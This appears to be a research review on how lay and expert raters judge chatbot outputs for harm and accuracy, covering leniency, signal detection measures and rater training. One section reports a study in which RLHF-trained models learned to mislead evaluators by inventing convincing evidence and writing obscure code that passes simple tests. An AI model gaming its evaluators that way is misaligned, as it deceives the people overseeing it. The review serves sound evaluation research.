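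Raters who aren't told how sure they must be before calling an output harmful have to choose a standard themselves. They may want near certainty if they think of "harmful" as an accusation, or flag anything doubtful if they think of it as a precaution. The jury experiments therefore suggest that equally knowledgeable raters could reach very different verdicts because they assume different standards, but they don't predict that uninstructed raters will be lenient.

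The seriousness of a label may also affect how readily raters apply it. According to Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller Johnson (2018), nearly all past research found that a more serious charge either made no difference to jurors or made them more inclined to acquit. Safety raters might likewise hesitate more to call an output "dangerous" than to call it "inappropriate", but this is a guess based on the analogy with jurors.

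### Assertive text

Language models can sound confident whether or not they are right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how a confident tone affects raters. They gave five models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and compared the results with outputs produced without such instructions. Two further versions varied how complex the language was. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers from Prolific looked for errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

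| Style of output | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, which contained the most. Even if every error they reported was real, these rates imply that they caught no more than 9% of the errors in assertive outputs and 57% in uncertain ones. They were lenient about accuracy in all three conditions, even though they had a definition of a factual error and instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

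The exact percentages are imprecise. If the 300 checked outputs were spread evenly over the five styles, each of the researchers' error rates is based on about 60 outputs and perhaps 6 to 14 errors. Uncertain outputs also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so tone wasn't the only difference between the styles. But the same pattern appeared when raters checked whether outputs misrepresented information in the prompt. Crowdworkers reported this in 2.6% of assertive outputs, and the researchers found it in 19.3%. For uncertain outputs, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

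First impressions can also make raters too severe. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some responses with the wrong prompt. This made the responses irrelevant but no less true, yet annotators reported more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect what amounts to a halo effect, and suggest that trained, well-motivated annotators might be less susceptible.

### Text trained to win approval

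Hosking and colleagues deliberately made their outputs assertive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated whether ordinary training can make wrong outputs more convincing without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, the model can learn to produce more of them.

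For one task, 35 evaluators hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for the answer. For the other, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 questions, without knowing which were which. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using different sources of human judgements.

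| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes on the public site Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. With the first kind of reward, evaluators' overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase, because evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, did worse after the models were trained, so the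 result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and no longer argued for one answer before switching to the other. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often.

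These evaluators had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones (in signal detection theory, their discrimination had fallen), because the two now looked more alike. If they had only become more generous, they would have approved more correct outputs too. The published approval and error rates imply that they approved correct outputs about as often as before in the programming task and with the Chatbot Arena reward, and less often with the other reward. Telling them to be stricter would have caught more wrong outputs, but they would also have rejected more correct ones.

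The time limits probably contributed, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no limit. But chatbot raters are often in a hurry too. Wen and colleagues point out that much crowdsourced feedback comes from untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on each judgement.

### Medical advice and disclaimers

Wrong medical advice is closer to what safety raters have to judge. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The researchers classed five of the replies as inaccurate without having a clinician review them. Tone, disclaimers and accuracy did not vary independently across the replies, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, so the survey can suggest causes but cannot isolate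 them.

Depending on the reply, 11% to 36% of participants agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate. The most widely believed inaccurate reply suggested that a headache with disturbed vision was probably just eye strain or dehydration. Across all five inaccurate replies, 58% of verdicts rated the advice as wrong, 19% were neutral and 23% rated it as accurate. For the ten accurate replies, the figures were 14%, 11% and 75%.

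Whether these participants were lenient depends on how neutral answers are counted. If a neutral answer counts as letting the advice pass, they missed 42% of the bad advice and wrongly flagged 14% of the good. That gives a c of about 0.45, close to the leniency of the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study of endorsement. If a neutral answer counts as a flag, they missed 23% of the bad advice and wrongly flagged 25% of the good, and c is almost exactly 0.

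Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tone had little influence, but participants hardly noticed the difference in tone. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how confident a reply sounded, they gave the replies meant to sound confident an average of 4.9 and those meant to sound tentative 5.0. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when raters do perceive an answer as more confident. The two inaccurate replies believed by most participants were both tentative, but they also concerned different symptoms from the confident ones, so the wording may not be the reason.

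The findings on disclaimers are similarly hard to interpret. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to nearly 90% for replies without one, and the disclaimers differed in wording and strength. Wanting a second opinion is also different from judging a reply harmful. A disclaimer could make people more cautious about following bad advice and still make the advice look more responsible to a safety rater.

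### What raters expect of a model

A rater may also have an opinion of the model before reading anything it writes. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 American crowdworkers to one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page described the model either accurately or as a better or worse model from the same family. Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description rated its usefulness and ease of use 0.43 standard deviations higher than people who had read an unflattering one, and its intelligence 0.66 standard deviations higher.

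Participants then worked with the model on an image, a job-related message and some humorous acronyms. The gap narrowed but didn't close. Opinions of the model rose or fell depending on how well people felt it had met their expectations. A one-standard-deviation difference in expectations met went with a change of about half a standard deviation in ratings. The quality of the finished work did not predict the change on either measure.

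That last result is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. That much noise would make it hard to detect a real link between quality and opinion. The participants also judged a model as a whole after working with it, so its reputation could influence them more than it would if they were rating a single output. Still, a safety rater who believes a company makes careful models might give their outputs the benefit of the doubt. Hiding the model's name, as Morabito and colleagues recommend for evaluations that rely on users' judgements, takes little effort and removes the most obvious cue for that belief.

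### From missed errors to missed harm

The work on assertiveness and RLHF doesn't show that people are lenient about harm when the text sounds convincing, because none of the experiments tested this. Hosking and colleagues first asked about harmful outputs, but found them in fewer than 1% of cases and dropped the question before they varied assertiveness. Wen and colleagues asked about correctness, and Morabito and colleagues asked about usefulness, ease of use and intelligence. Denecke and Gabarron came closest, because they studied advice about chest pain, which can kill if it is wrong, but they asked whether the advice was accurate rather than whether it was harmful.

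The inference is sound when an output is harmful because it is false, as with advice to feed grapes to dogs. How much this distorts a safety evaluation depends on what share of the harmful outputs are of this kind. Suppose persuasive writing makes raters miss an extra 24% of false advice, about the increase Wen and colleagues found for wrong answers to reading questions. If false advice makes up a fifth of the harmful outputs, and persuasive writing doesn't affect how raters judge the rest, the overall false-safe rate rises by only about five percentage points.

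For other harms, the same credulity can make raters more severe. Instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous if they work, so a lay rater who believes a confident but useless recipe will think it more harmful than a chemist would, and could raise a false alarm. Threats and insults often contain no factual claim to misjudge, and an assertive threat may well seem worse than a hesitant one.

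A direct test would use harmful and harmless outputs that already have reference labels. Researchers would write an assertive and a hesitant version of each without changing its content, then randomly assign the versions to raters who have no instructions about what counts as harmful. They could compare c and d′ between the two versions for each kind of harm. If the reasoning above is right, assertive wording should make lay raters more lenient about false medical advice and more severe about weapon recipes that don't work.

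## Lay raters and experts compared on the same outputs

The most direct way to look for leniency is to compare lay and expert ratings of the same outputs. Only a few studies come close to doing this. Most of them asked lay raters about something related to harm, such as accuracy, and most gave at least some instructions, so their results are only partial evidence of how lay people rate harm without guidance.

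### Noticing what a kind reply endorses

Chi and colleagues, whose lay raters missed 40% of chatbots' endorsements, ran one of the most careful of these comparisons. They took 30 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Each of the 94 participants read one post and its three replies, so each reply received about three lay ratings. Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently rated 60 of the 90 replies without knowing which role the model had played.

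These lay raters had plenty of guidance about what to look for. They used an adapted version of the experts' rubric, which covers nine behaviours. Three are forms of comfort, three offer the user a new perspective, and three are forms of endorsement: presenting a guess about someone's motives as fact ("They clearly don't respect you"), agreeing with the user about who is to blame, and heightening emotions.

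Chi and colleagues report error rates for the three groups rather than for each of the nine behaviours. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those rates using the signal detection formulas.

| Behaviour | Lay majority missed it when present | Lay majority reported it when absent | Discrimination, d′ | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 14% | 41% | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| New perspective | 33% | 20% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
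| Endorsement | 40% | 14% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Lay raters recognised all three kinds of behaviour about equally well, but their thresholds for reporting each one differed. They were quick to say that a reply comforted the user and slower to say that it endorsed the user's view. Both errors make a reply look better than it is. But the raters also overlooked a third of the new perspectives the chatbot offered, so they didn't favour it in everything.

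The figures for endorsement are the least reliable. The two experts agreed much less about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40) than about comfort (0.80), and the error rates cover only the cases on which they agreed. On ratings of strength, the average lay score matched the average expert score about as well as one expert matched the other, but this comparison favors the averages because they are steadier than single ratings. The 30 confirmed endorsements came from only 60 replies, and several may come from the same reply, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the 25% to 58% range for the false-safe rate. The researchers preregistered their predictions about how consistent lay raters would be, but treated agreement between lay people and experts as secondary or exploratory.

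A general question about helpfulness revealed even less. The model endorsed users' views more as a friend than as a therapist, yet lay raters found the two roles almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They did notice some difference between the roles, since they guessed the model's role correctly 48% of the time, against 33% by chance.

### Medical answers that look fine

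People judged much more leniently when asked only a yes-or-no question about validity. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of them said "maybe" or "no". Then 96 people recruited online each judged ten answers, drawn from 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

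Lay raters called 87% of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers valid, along with 95% of its high-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. With the physicians' accuracy labels as the reference, the lay raters' false-safe rate for GPT-3's answers was 87% and their false-alarm rate was 5%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5, meaning the raters could barely tell the better answers from the worse ones, and a c of about 1.4, meaning they accepted nearly all of them.

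The reference labels have two weaknesses, however. Three "maybes" and a "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so some of those answers may have been vague or incomplete without being dangerous. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, and scored the GPT-3 answers significantly lower than those. Six other physicians rated the same material without knowing the source and found no significant difference. Part of the gap between lay people and experts may therefore exist because the experts rated answers more harshly when they knew AI had written them. In a separate experiment with 100 lay participants, labeling answers as written by a doctor or an AI had little effect on most ratings.

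The participants could also be harsh, rejecting 19% of the doctors' answers compared with 13% of the low-accuracy GPT-3 answers, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also found the doctors harder to understand. One HealthTap doctor's advice on taping fingers before a football game is full of typing errors and unclosed brackets, while GPT-3's answer to the same question reads smoothly. If lay raters take clear writing as a sign of sound medicine, they will be too lenient with mistakes that are well written and too strict with good advice that isn't.

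Participants in the study rated low-accuracy AI answers about the same as doctors' answers, and they were imagining themselves as patients rather than seeking help. Later accounts sometimes overstate this result. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that patients often trust AI recommendations more than clinicians' even when the AI is demonstrably wrong. How lenient raters are also depends heavily on the items they rate and the question they are asked. Denecke and Gabarron's participants missed at most 42% of the inaccurate advice.

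Physicians sometimes object to things a lay reader has no way of noticing. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged 888 answers that four chatbots gave to ordinary health questions. Their instructions gave examples of what to look for. Salty broth sounds like sensible advice for someone who is ill, but it could harm a week-old baby. An answer about giving up alcohol may be correct in every sentence but omit that withdrawal can be physically dangerous, and a rater can object to the omission only if they know about that danger.

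The physicians judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13% of GPT-4o's. Only one physician rated each question, and no lay people took part, but we can estimate what lay raters would have reported if they had made errors at the rates in Shekar and colleagues' experiment. Out of 1,000 Claude answers, they would flag about 7 of the 50 unsafe ones and 48 of the 950 safe ones, for a total of about 5%. Out of 1,000 GPT-4o answers, they would flag about 17 of the 130 unsafe ones and 44 of the 870 safe ones, for a total of about 6%. The two chatbots would look almost equally safe, although the physicians judged GPT-4o's answers unsafe more than twice as often. The total for Claude would be about right, but most of the flagged answers would be safe.

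### When lay people know the danger first-hand

People without professional training may still have relevant experience. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot advice for people whose partners use technology to spy on, harass or control them. They recruited 114 survivors of such abuse through Prolific and showed each of them five of the answers that four chatbots gave to 45 questions. The survivors rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Separately, two researchers used a rubric and advice from support organisations to rate 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety. They found 86% of them deficient in at least one respect.

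Survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that the experts considered perfect and the rest. This is weak evidence that survivors can't recognize bad advice, because the comparison included only 22 perfect answers and could easily have missed a real difference. The survivors also did not say whether the answers were safe. Someone can feel able to follow advice while doubting that it is wise, so the study provides no false-safe or false-alarm rate.

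Survivors' ratings of the four chatbots may show leniency. The experts judged 74% of the answers from Aimee, a chatbot for people facing partner violence, to be unsafe, the highest share for any of the chatbots. Yet survivors gave Aimee the highest average confidence score (2.35 out of 3) and the lowest difficulty score. They were least confident in Ruth, another specialist chatbot, and often complained that its answers were overwhelming. With only four chatbots to compare, the length of the answers could explain survivors' ratings as well as a failure to see danger could.

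Survivors could be expected to notice some problems in the answers but not others. All four chatbots sometimes recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, as protection against spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment. A VPN stops none of these, but a person needs some technical knowledge to realise that. The experts also noted 80 cases in which an answer failed to warn that changing an account or device might provoke the abuser. Survivors raised their fear of escalation 72 times in written comments, although the questions had covered only confidence and difficulty. They understood this risk better than lay raters usually do, but the rating scale gave them no direct way to use that knowledge.

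### Harm in technical terms and harm in plain sight

A rater can miss a harm because of one unfamiliar term. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,275 prompts and responses from finance, medicine and law that use technical terms. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so hiding a large one makes the asset look safer than it is. A rater who knows only the ordinary meaning of "haircut" cannot recognise the fraud, although the word "obscure" might make them suspicious.

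The haircut example is a request, but the same thing can happen with outputs. One harmful response in the dataset gives orderly instructions, which call for sterile equipment, for giving a nutrient solution as an enema. The solution is meant to go into a vein, and an untrained person who follows the instructions risks infection and a dangerous salt imbalance. The emphasis on sterile equipment could make the response look more responsible to a lay reader.

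Choi and colleagues tested moderation software, rather than human raters, on these items. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 100%. On responses, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.6%, which means it caught almost nothing. WildGuard, a filter built on a language model, scored 77.4%, and the researchers' own filter scored 92.7%. When they removed the specialist material from their filter's training data, its score fell by 8 points on prompts but by less than 1 point on responses. This may be because a full answer explains jargon that a short question leaves unexplained, which would help human raters too. But the underlying language model may already have been able to interpret the jargon, which a lay rater could not do. The labels are also limited, because people with professional experience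 checked only those for finance.

Many other harms can be recognised from the text alone, and lay raters seem to judge these better. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of graduate students judge three small models' replies to prompts likely to draw harmful content. The five criteria covered discrimination, offensive content, encouragement of violence or crime, leaks of personal information, and encouragement of bullying and similar behaviour. The students gave harmless outputs a 0 and ranked the rest from 1 to 3, with 3 for the most harmful. The researchers left out misinformation because fact-checking would have been too difficult, which removed most of the cases where a rater's lack of knowledge would matter.

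Two of the researchers acted as experts and rated the outputs for 85 of the 984 prompts. The students' rankings scored 0.66 for similarity to the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of three large language models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The students also called more outputs harmful than the models did. The smallest gap was on one small model's outputs, where the students flagged 61% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 56%.

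The students were therefore more severe than automated judges, but the published scores don't show whether they were more lenient or more severe than the experts. They also weren't typical crowdworkers, because they studied language technology and their course grade depended partly on how well a sample of their rankings agreed with the graders' rankings. The experts came from the same field and had no stated specialism in harm, so the two groups were already similar.

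### A crowd and a company's safety experts

In the largest comparison, lay raters were mostly more lenient than experts, although they at first appear stricter. It uses the 350 conversations for which Aroyo and colleagues collected ratings from 104 Americans. In these conversations, people had deliberately tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. The reference labels came from the company's trust-and-safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One expert judged each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the verdict.

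The crowd's majority vote disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4% (roughly 105 and 14 conversations). The sampling plan aimed for an even split between safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts' labels were evenly split, the crowd's false-safe rate was about 60% and its false-alarm rate about 8%, for a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 0.8. If the experts had judged 60% of the conversations unsafe, the false-safe rate would be 50%, still far above the false-alarm rate.

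The crowd was lenient even though a "Yes" to any of the 16 safety questions was enough for a rater to flag a conversation. Majority voting made an unsafe label less likely. Individual raters called a conversation unsafe in 33% of their ratings, but with an even split in the experts' labels, the majority called only about 24% of conversations unsafe.

Random carelessness cannot explain the gap. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) randomly split the raters in half and found that the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. A second crowd of the same kind would very probably have passed the same conversations.

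The crowd and the experts may have disagreed partly because they applied different standards. The questions covered political affiliation and the promotion of brands or celebrities as well as dangerous content. A company has good reasons to keep its chatbot from praising a politician, but an ordinary person may see no harm in it. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) connect the disagreements to the structure and content of the dialogues and to the reasons for the ratings. They argue against automatically treating the experts' labels as the truth. The crowd was lenient by the company's standard, but the disagreements don't show how many real dangers it missed.

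The apparent evidence of strictness comes from a comparison with GPT-4. Movva and colleagues had the model rate the same conversations and examined those where it disagreed with most of the human raters. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that the majority rated unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous reply, such as recommending honesty in a relationship. The raters seemed to object to a chatbot giving advice on such matters at all. GPT-4 rated another 21 conversations unsafe that most people rated safe. In 15 of them, the chatbot had made a biased remark, such as a flattering stereotype, or had responded neutrally to something hateful.

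GPT-4's verdict is not a reference label, so the 27 conversations don't by themselves show that people were too strict. The crowd was stricter than the experts on only about 14 conversations in the whole set, so the experts must also have judged at least a dozen or so of the 27 unsafe. By the experts' labels, GPT-4 was too lenient on those. This count is approximate because the two analyses used slightly different groups of raters. The researchers did not publish the full guidelines, so raters who objected to advice may also have been following instructions. Some of the 27 cases plausibly show raters being too strict about harmless advice, but this was much rarer than leniency.

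### What tips the error one way or the other

Across these comparisons, lay raters seem most likely to be lenient when the wording gives no sign of the harm. The problem may be a missing warning, a remedy that doesn't work, a specialist term, or agreement that sounds like sympathy. A rater who doesn't notice the problem sees an ordinary, helpful answer and has no reason to flag it. Fluent writing strengthens that impression. A rubric helps only if it supplies what the rater lacks, and people missed endorsements in emotional support even though they had a description of the behaviour.

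Raters seem more likely to be too harsh when the content is sound but the wording or topic is off-putting. Lay people rejected a fifth of the doctors' hard-to-read answers, and participants in *How I Aligned Your Model* often distrusted fictional scenarios labelled benign. With insults, threats and other open hostility, the wording usually leads raters to the right judgement, which probably helped the students who ranked the small models' outputs.

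Lay raters can be too lenient or too strict about medical advice, depending on the question they are asked. They may accept a fluent mistake when asked whether an answer is valid, because they can't check it. The same people may object to harmless advice when asked whether a chatbot's reply is safe, because they don't think a chatbot should give medical advice at all. If the evaluator doesn't specify the question, each rater has to pick one, and the same panel may make both errors.

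## Experiments that give raters guidance

Guidance can warn raters against being too generous, teach them a standard, point out what they may have missed in an output, or tell them who will act on it. A warning should mainly change how harmful an output must seem before raters mark it as harmful, while pointing out a missed fact should help them tell harmful outputs from safe ones. Researchers have tested all four kinds of guidance, but mostly with automated judges or with people rating employees or online posts.

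### Warnings against lenient scores

For decades, psychologists tried to reduce leniency by telling raters about it. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, describes a 1948 version in which a trainer defined leniency and halo errors and told raters not to make them. Such training lowers scores. Raczynski (2014), in a dissertation on training essay markers, recounts a 1978 experiment in which Bernardin gave students either an hour of training, five minutes or none before they rated their college instructors. The more training the students had, the less lenient their ratings looked.

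Bernardin had only assumed that less lenient ratings were also more accurate. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence tested this by randomly assigning 72 students to three groups. One group learned to avoid lenient and halo-like scores, another discussed what good, average and poor performance would look like on each aspect of the job, and the third had no training. All of them then scored two instructors from 1 to 7 on 13 aspects of their work. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared these scores with those of a separate group of raters. The students who had learned to avoid leniency were less lenient, but also significantly less accurate than the students without training.

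The most likely explanation is that the raters had learned to give lower scores without learning which scores to lower. Suppose three chatbot answers deserve safety scores of 6, 5 and 2 out of 7, and a rater gives them 6, 5 and 4. The rater's average is two-thirds of a point too high, all because of the bad answer. After a warning about leniency, the rater takes a point off everything and gives 5, 4 and 3. The average is now only a third of a point too low, but each score is off by a full point, compared with two-thirds of a point on average before the warning.

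The experiment was weak in that it had only two instructors, and Raczynski says Bernardin and Pence gave little information about the credentials of the raters who supplied the reference scores. Other studies also found that warnings don't help, though not all found that they do harm. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) split 123 raters between training on rating errors and no training, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Raters in a 1988 study by Hedge and Kavanagh became less accurate after such training.

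### Practice with a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what each score means instead of how often to use it. Stamoulis describes the procedure Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981. Trainees read a job description, discuss what the job requires, and score three short accounts of an employee's work, one outstanding, one average and one unsatisfactory. They justify their scores, and the trainer then gives the correct scores and explains them. The equivalent for safety ratings would be practice on outputs that experts had already labelled, with an explanation of each label.

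In 1984, Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to frame-of-reference training, warnings about rating errors, both, or neither. The students then rated videos of managers dealing with employees. Raczynski reports that the ratings were closest to an expert panel's scores among students who had only the frame-of-reference training, and furthest from them among students who had only the warnings.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled 29 studies of rater training and found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and also concluded that it works.

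Researchers measure rating accuracy in several ways, some of which cannot detect leniency. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on Borman's differential accuracy, which uses the correlation between a rater's scores and the reference scores. As Stamoulis points out, a correlation does not reflect the distance between the two. If experts score three answers 1, 3 and 5 and a rater scores them 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is perfect even though every score is two points too generous. Gains on this measure are therefore evidence that raters got better at telling answers apart, but provide little evidence about whether they became less lenient.

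Stamoulis's experiment measured leniency separately from the ability to tell performances apart. One measure, elevation, compares a rater's overall average with the experts' average, so it captures both leniency and severity. Three others capture how well the rater distinguishes between people, between aspects of performance, and between each person's strengths and weaknesses. Stamoulis reports that frame-of-reference training improved those three, but does not report an improvement in elevation. A 1984 study by McIntyre, Smith and Hassett is more encouraging, because its clearest gain was on a measure of how far ratings were from the experts'. But the ratings may have become less scattered without becoming less lenient.

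It is also unclear which part of the training improves ratings. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) found that repeated practice made raters more accurate, especially when they received feedback on it. Teaching the standards made raters agree more with one another but did not further improve their accuracy. If safety raters respond the same way, they could agree more after studying a rubric but still make the same mistakes as before.

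Training doesn't necessarily give raters the same threshold. Raczynski describes a 1998 study by Weigle in which 16 essay markers scored the same essays before and after group training. They became more consistent, but some were still harsher than others. In Raczynski's own experiment, 66 markers received either group or self-paced training, assigned at random, then scored 50 essays that experts had already scored. The self-paced training was cheaper and worked as well as the group sessions, so it may suit evaluators whose raters work from home.

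### Explanations of what a post implies

The people in these experiments rated job performance and essays. The closest experiment to safety rating is in *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), where 454 crowdworkers acted as content moderators. Each judged the same 30 online posts, all written by people rather than language models. The researchers chose ten easy posts, ten toxic posts that an automated classifier had rated harmless, and ten harmless posts that it had rated toxic.

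The researchers randomly assigned the crowdworkers to four conditions. Some saw only the post, and some also saw the name of the group it might target. Others saw a short explanation of what the post implied, written by either the researchers or GPT-3.5. For a toxic post, the explanation named the targeted group and the stereotype. For a harmless one, it explained why the post was acceptable, for example "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

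The researchers' explanations reduced both kinds of error. The rates below cover the 20 difficult posts and were calculated from the accuracy figures and gains that Zhang and colleagues published.

| | No explanation | GPT-3.5's explanation | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-safe rate | 43% | 44% | 36% |
| False-alarm rate | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
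| Threshold, c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With the researchers' explanations, the crowdworkers became better at telling toxic posts from harmless ones, while their threshold hardly moved. They were slightly lenient before and slightly lenient afterwards. This is the opposite of what a warning against leniency should do. (The figures for GPT-3.5's explanations are less certain. The abstract reports a gain of 2.4 percentage points on the difficult toxic posts, whereas the detailed results imply almost no change.)

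The crowdworkers still passed 36% of the difficult toxic posts when they were shown a correct explanation of the stereotype. The explanations removed only about a sixth of the original misses, so a lack of information alone can't account for most of them. Some people may have skimmed the explanation, and others may have understood it but seen nothing wrong with the post. Participants who were more liberal labelled more posts correctly than those who were more conservative, which suggests that personal standards played a part.

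The scale also accounts for some of the misses. Participants could allow a post, choose "Lenient" to show it with a warning, choose "Moderate", or block it. Zhang and colleagues counted the first two choices as judging the post non-toxic, so someone who recognised a stereotype but thought a warning was enough was counted as having missed it.

A more serious problem is that the explanations indicated whether each post was toxic. Zhang and colleagues hoped the explanations would make people think more carefully, but people could also do better by simply accepting them. The errors in GPT-3.5's explanations suggest that many did. Only 60% of its explanations of the difficult toxic posts were correct. When it described one toxic post as harmless, the share of participants who flagged the post fell from 55% to 40%. For a post that stereotyped transgender people, its explanation raised the share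 from 40% to 60%. A wrong explanation can evidently make raters more lenient almost as easily as a correct one can make them stricter.

Naming only the targeted group didn't improve accuracy. Participants given only this information took about four seconds longer per post than those without help, a slowdown similar to that of participants who read full explanations. Of those told only the group, 56% found the work mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those given full explanations. Knowing that a post might concern a particular group seems to have given them more to think about without helping them judge the post.

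Every participant in *BIASX*, including those who saw no explanations, had definitions of the four labels and went through four rounds of training. They also had to label two easy posts correctly before they could take part. The study therefore doesn't show how people rate without any guidance. Uninstructed raters might have done worse and gained more from the explanations, or they might have been less sure how to use them.

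### Highlighted keywords

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which Google gave its content moderators a lighter kind of hint. The moderators were experienced, had written policies to follow, and worked on a queue of English-language posts that users had reported. A language model picked out keywords that explained its own verdict, and the moderators saw those words highlighted in the text.

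With the highlights, the moderators caught more of the violations. Their recall rose by nine percentage points, so the false-safe rate fell by nine points. Their precision, the share of their flags that were correct, rose by 11 points, and they took about as long as before. A stricter threshold alone would probably have raised recall but lowered precision, so the moderators seem to have become better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

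The pilot wasn't randomised, however. Thomas and colleagues compared two weeks with highlights to the previous two weeks without them, using just over 500 posts from each period. The moderators had all chosen to use the feature, and they may have tried harder because it interested them. They may also have been improving anyway, and the later posts may have been easier. The direction of the result is plausible, but some of the improvement could have happened without the highlights.

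Highlighting is of limited help to raters who don't know what a harmful term means. When Thomas and colleagues checked past verdicts, they found a comment consisting of the word "nice", a thumbs-up and the number 88, a Nazi code that the moderator had apparently missed. A highlight would help a moderator who had overlooked the number, but one who had never heard of the code would still need an explanation. Thomas and colleagues also warn that this kind of assistance may bias people towards the model's verdict. Moderators might learn to treat text without highlights as safe.

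### Information about the user

Sometimes raters need to know about the user to judge whether an output is harmful. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less and exercise more is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. A rater who sees only the question and the answer can't tell which of them is asking.

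Kempermann and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the answers instead of people. It scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again with a particular user's profile.

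This table averages the scores that Kempermann and colleagues report for the three chatbots.

| What o3 knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
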